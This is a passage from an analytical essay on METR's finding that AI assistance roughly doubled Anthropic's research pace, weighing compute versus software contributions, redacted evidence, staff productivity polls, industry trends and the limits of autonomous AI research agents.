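$$m = \frac{a - s}{1 - s}$$

| Compute's earlier share | Overall progress 1.3× as fast | 1.9× as fast | 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5× | 2.4× | 4× |
| One half | 1.6× | 2.8× | 5× |
| Two thirds | 1.9× | 3.7× | 7× |

So if METR is right, the more someone credits compute with past progress, the larger the change in software they have to accept. The formula is only a rough guide, because it treats the contributions of compute and software as separate. For example, some of the methods Anthropic found in 2026 may have been worth more because its training runs had grown.

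METR's statement also covers only training compute. If Anthropic's spending on experiments or on running AI agents grew unusually fast, compute contributed to the acceleration through those uses. METR counts an agent that writes code for a researcher as "use of AI", but running the agent also takes compute.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, but is very uncertain about the number. It thinks AI's contribution has grown over time and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

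The public part of the argument works mostly by elimination. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would probably have to grow a great deal for progress to speed up. Training compute hadn't started growing faster, but the use of AI had expanded enormously. Interviews and staff surveys were also consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR could compare this evidence with staff numbers and with Anthropic's records of which employees had contributed which improvements, but outsiders can't do the same.

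AI's 80% share of the acceleration amounts to a bit under 40% of Anthropic's current progress. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9 and AI's part of it is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI assistance makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

Arguments by elimination call for caution because the pace of progress has nearly doubled before without automated researchers. The ECI's rise accelerated by 90% in April 2024, by Epoch AI's calculation, which is nearly as large as the acceleration at Anthropic. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. AI systems were doing very little AI research at the time, so the acceleration at Anthropic could also have happened without automated researchers.

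METR presumably looked for another cause of this kind, since it saw the records of algorithmic efficiency. It also allows that non-AI causes were important in late 2025. Its judgement deserves more weight than an outsider's inference from a graph, but its 80% figure is still a judgement. If people found one large improvement and AI agents then helped to develop it over the next six months, it may be unclear how much credit each deserves.

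### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose where they depended on redacted material.

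The missing pages might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. Outside researchers might still have spotted an error or found a better explanation. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks",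 including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published, so it might have wanted a flattering result. However, METR also reviewed the public risk report that Anthropic had released in August and found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR doesn't seem to have been seeking a dramatic result either. According to thezvi, its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026.

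Thezvi mainly objects to the secrecy. He accepts the conclusion, which he had already reached from other evidence, and suggests that the United States Congress should demand the full report. That is reasonable for a finding this important, but giving a second group the same access would be even more useful, because the dispute is over how to interpret ambiguous data.

### Why twelvefold productivity is not twelvefold progress

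Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates than METR did. In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

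METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's surveys in a review of the company's February risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Part of the problem is that people may report how much faster they do a task when the question is how much more valuable their work has become. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools, but the median estimates of the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times as high. A researcher who can make ten charts in the time one used to take may only have needed two, so the other eight add little to the research. Even the lower numbers may be inflated, since METR saw tentative reasons to doubt their size.

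Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a stricter definition. On one straightforward reading, a fourfold productivity gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. The author considers a gain of that size very unlikely. By the same definition, a twelvefold gain would be equivalent to each employee doing more than a week of ordinary work every morning, in every part of the job.

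Code output is a more objective measure. Kwa (2026) estimates a more than twofold gain, based on Anthropic's contributors merging 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI systems write longer programs for the same job, the true gain is smaller. Kwa says others at METR disagree with him.

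Suppose, though, that the twelvefold figure were right but experiment compute didn't grow to match. Under the earlier assumptions (an elasticity of 1, labour counting for a third of research effort and an exponent of 0.7 for duplicated work), research effort rises 2.3-fold and software improves 1.8 times as fast. If software is half of progress and training compute keeps growing steadily, overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast. If labour instead counts for half of research effort, overall progress is 1.7 times as fast.

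The polls and the index are therefore compatible in principle, even though one figure is six times the other. On the same assumptions, AI would have to make researchers about 22 times as productive to account for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, or 8 times as productive if labour made up half of research effort. Both numbers are well above what Redwood Research or Kwa would defend.

If the elasticity were 0.5, no increase in labour would be enough, so METR's findings are hard to reconcile with a tight experiment bottleneck. Either experiments limited Anthropic less than in the pessimistic models, or AI helped in ways that a count of extra labour leaves out, such as reducing the compute each experiment needs. It's also possible that the AECI overstates the acceleration or that METR gives AI too much credit. This inference relies on assumptions too rough to rule out moderate bottlenecks, but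 it is some of the first evidence on the question from a real laboratory.

### The rest of the industry

Progress across the industry looks steadier. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the score of the best released model from any company has risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. If the whole industry had sped up 1.9-fold in October 2025, the best score would have been around 12 points above that trend by September 2026. Epoch AI's intervals for recent models usually extend no more than about 5 points from the score, so a deviation that large would be easy to detect.

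This contradicts any claim that released models everywhere are now improving twice as fast, but it is consistent with METR's finding about Anthropic, because the industry's frontier depends only on the best model at each moment. A company that starts 10 points behind the frontier and improves by 26.6 points a year, while the frontier rises by 14, needs more than nine months to catch up. Until then, its doubled pace has no effect on the frontier. The industry line also leaves out unreleased models, and including them raised METR's estimate.

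If Anthropic keeps up this pace and releases its models, the industry's trend line should bend upwards within about a year. If it stays straight, either the AECI measured something narrower than general capability or the acceleration didn't last. Outsiders can check this without Anthropic's private data.

Comparisons between the two indexes can also mislead. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale, and on his chart Claude Mythos looks like a continuation of the industry trend. On Anthropic's own chart, it is well ahead of the trend. A reader discussing an essay by Benjamin Todd explained that both charts use the same Anthropic data, but Naam's compares Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google, while Anthropic's compares it only with earlier Claude models. So Mythos could be a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the industry.

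Naam also reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, with no acceleration. These tasks are closer than most benchmark questions to what a feedback loop would need, and they're often harder to check. Epoch AI had already warned in its study of the 2024 acceleration that progress may not have sped up as much on hard-to-verify tasks. METR limits its own conclusion to well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the acceleration extends beyond them. The results may therefore differ because they cover different kinds of work. But if models are improving quickly only on tasks where a program can check the answer, there is less reason to expect runaway progress in research.

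Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. This was the first time Google had included such an assessment, as thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* points out.

On 30 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that the company's faster progress was due to advances in recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to develop later ones while people still oversee the work. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves* (2026), which summarises the interview, gives no measurement of the speed-up.

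These two statements conflict unless something changed in a few weeks or Kavukcuoglu was describing a modest effect. Automating some components can help noticeably without speeding up the whole process much. A formal assessment is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview, but both come from Google, and no outside group has done there what METR did at Anthropic. Google may also have been behind, which would fit with Anthropic using stronger models internally at the time.

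### Assistance and autonomy

METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. It understood that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon be able to.

A test of whole research projects had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was much the same.

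Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been strict in judging someone else's approach to their own question. Still, the failure is informative because the agents could do the programming but apparently lacked something else that makes research acceptable to experts. This is consistent with METR's result, since an assistant that does all the engineering could save a good researcher a great deal of time even if it can't produce a good paper alone.

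Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's record of the share of research work that Claude leads. That share could rise steeply while progress speeds up only a little, if Claude first takes over tasks that people were already finishing quickly.

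METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It sees this and the absence of strongly diminishing returns as reasons to think there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view.

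An input can also limit how much progress accelerates without stopping progress. If a shortage of experiments held Anthropic to twice its old pace, the company would still be improving quickly. METR examined a company whose training compute was still growing, and it did not assume a fixed stock of chips in its forecast for the next 12 months. The acceleration it measured could therefore continue for a year without showing whether software progress can sustain itself once compute stops growing.
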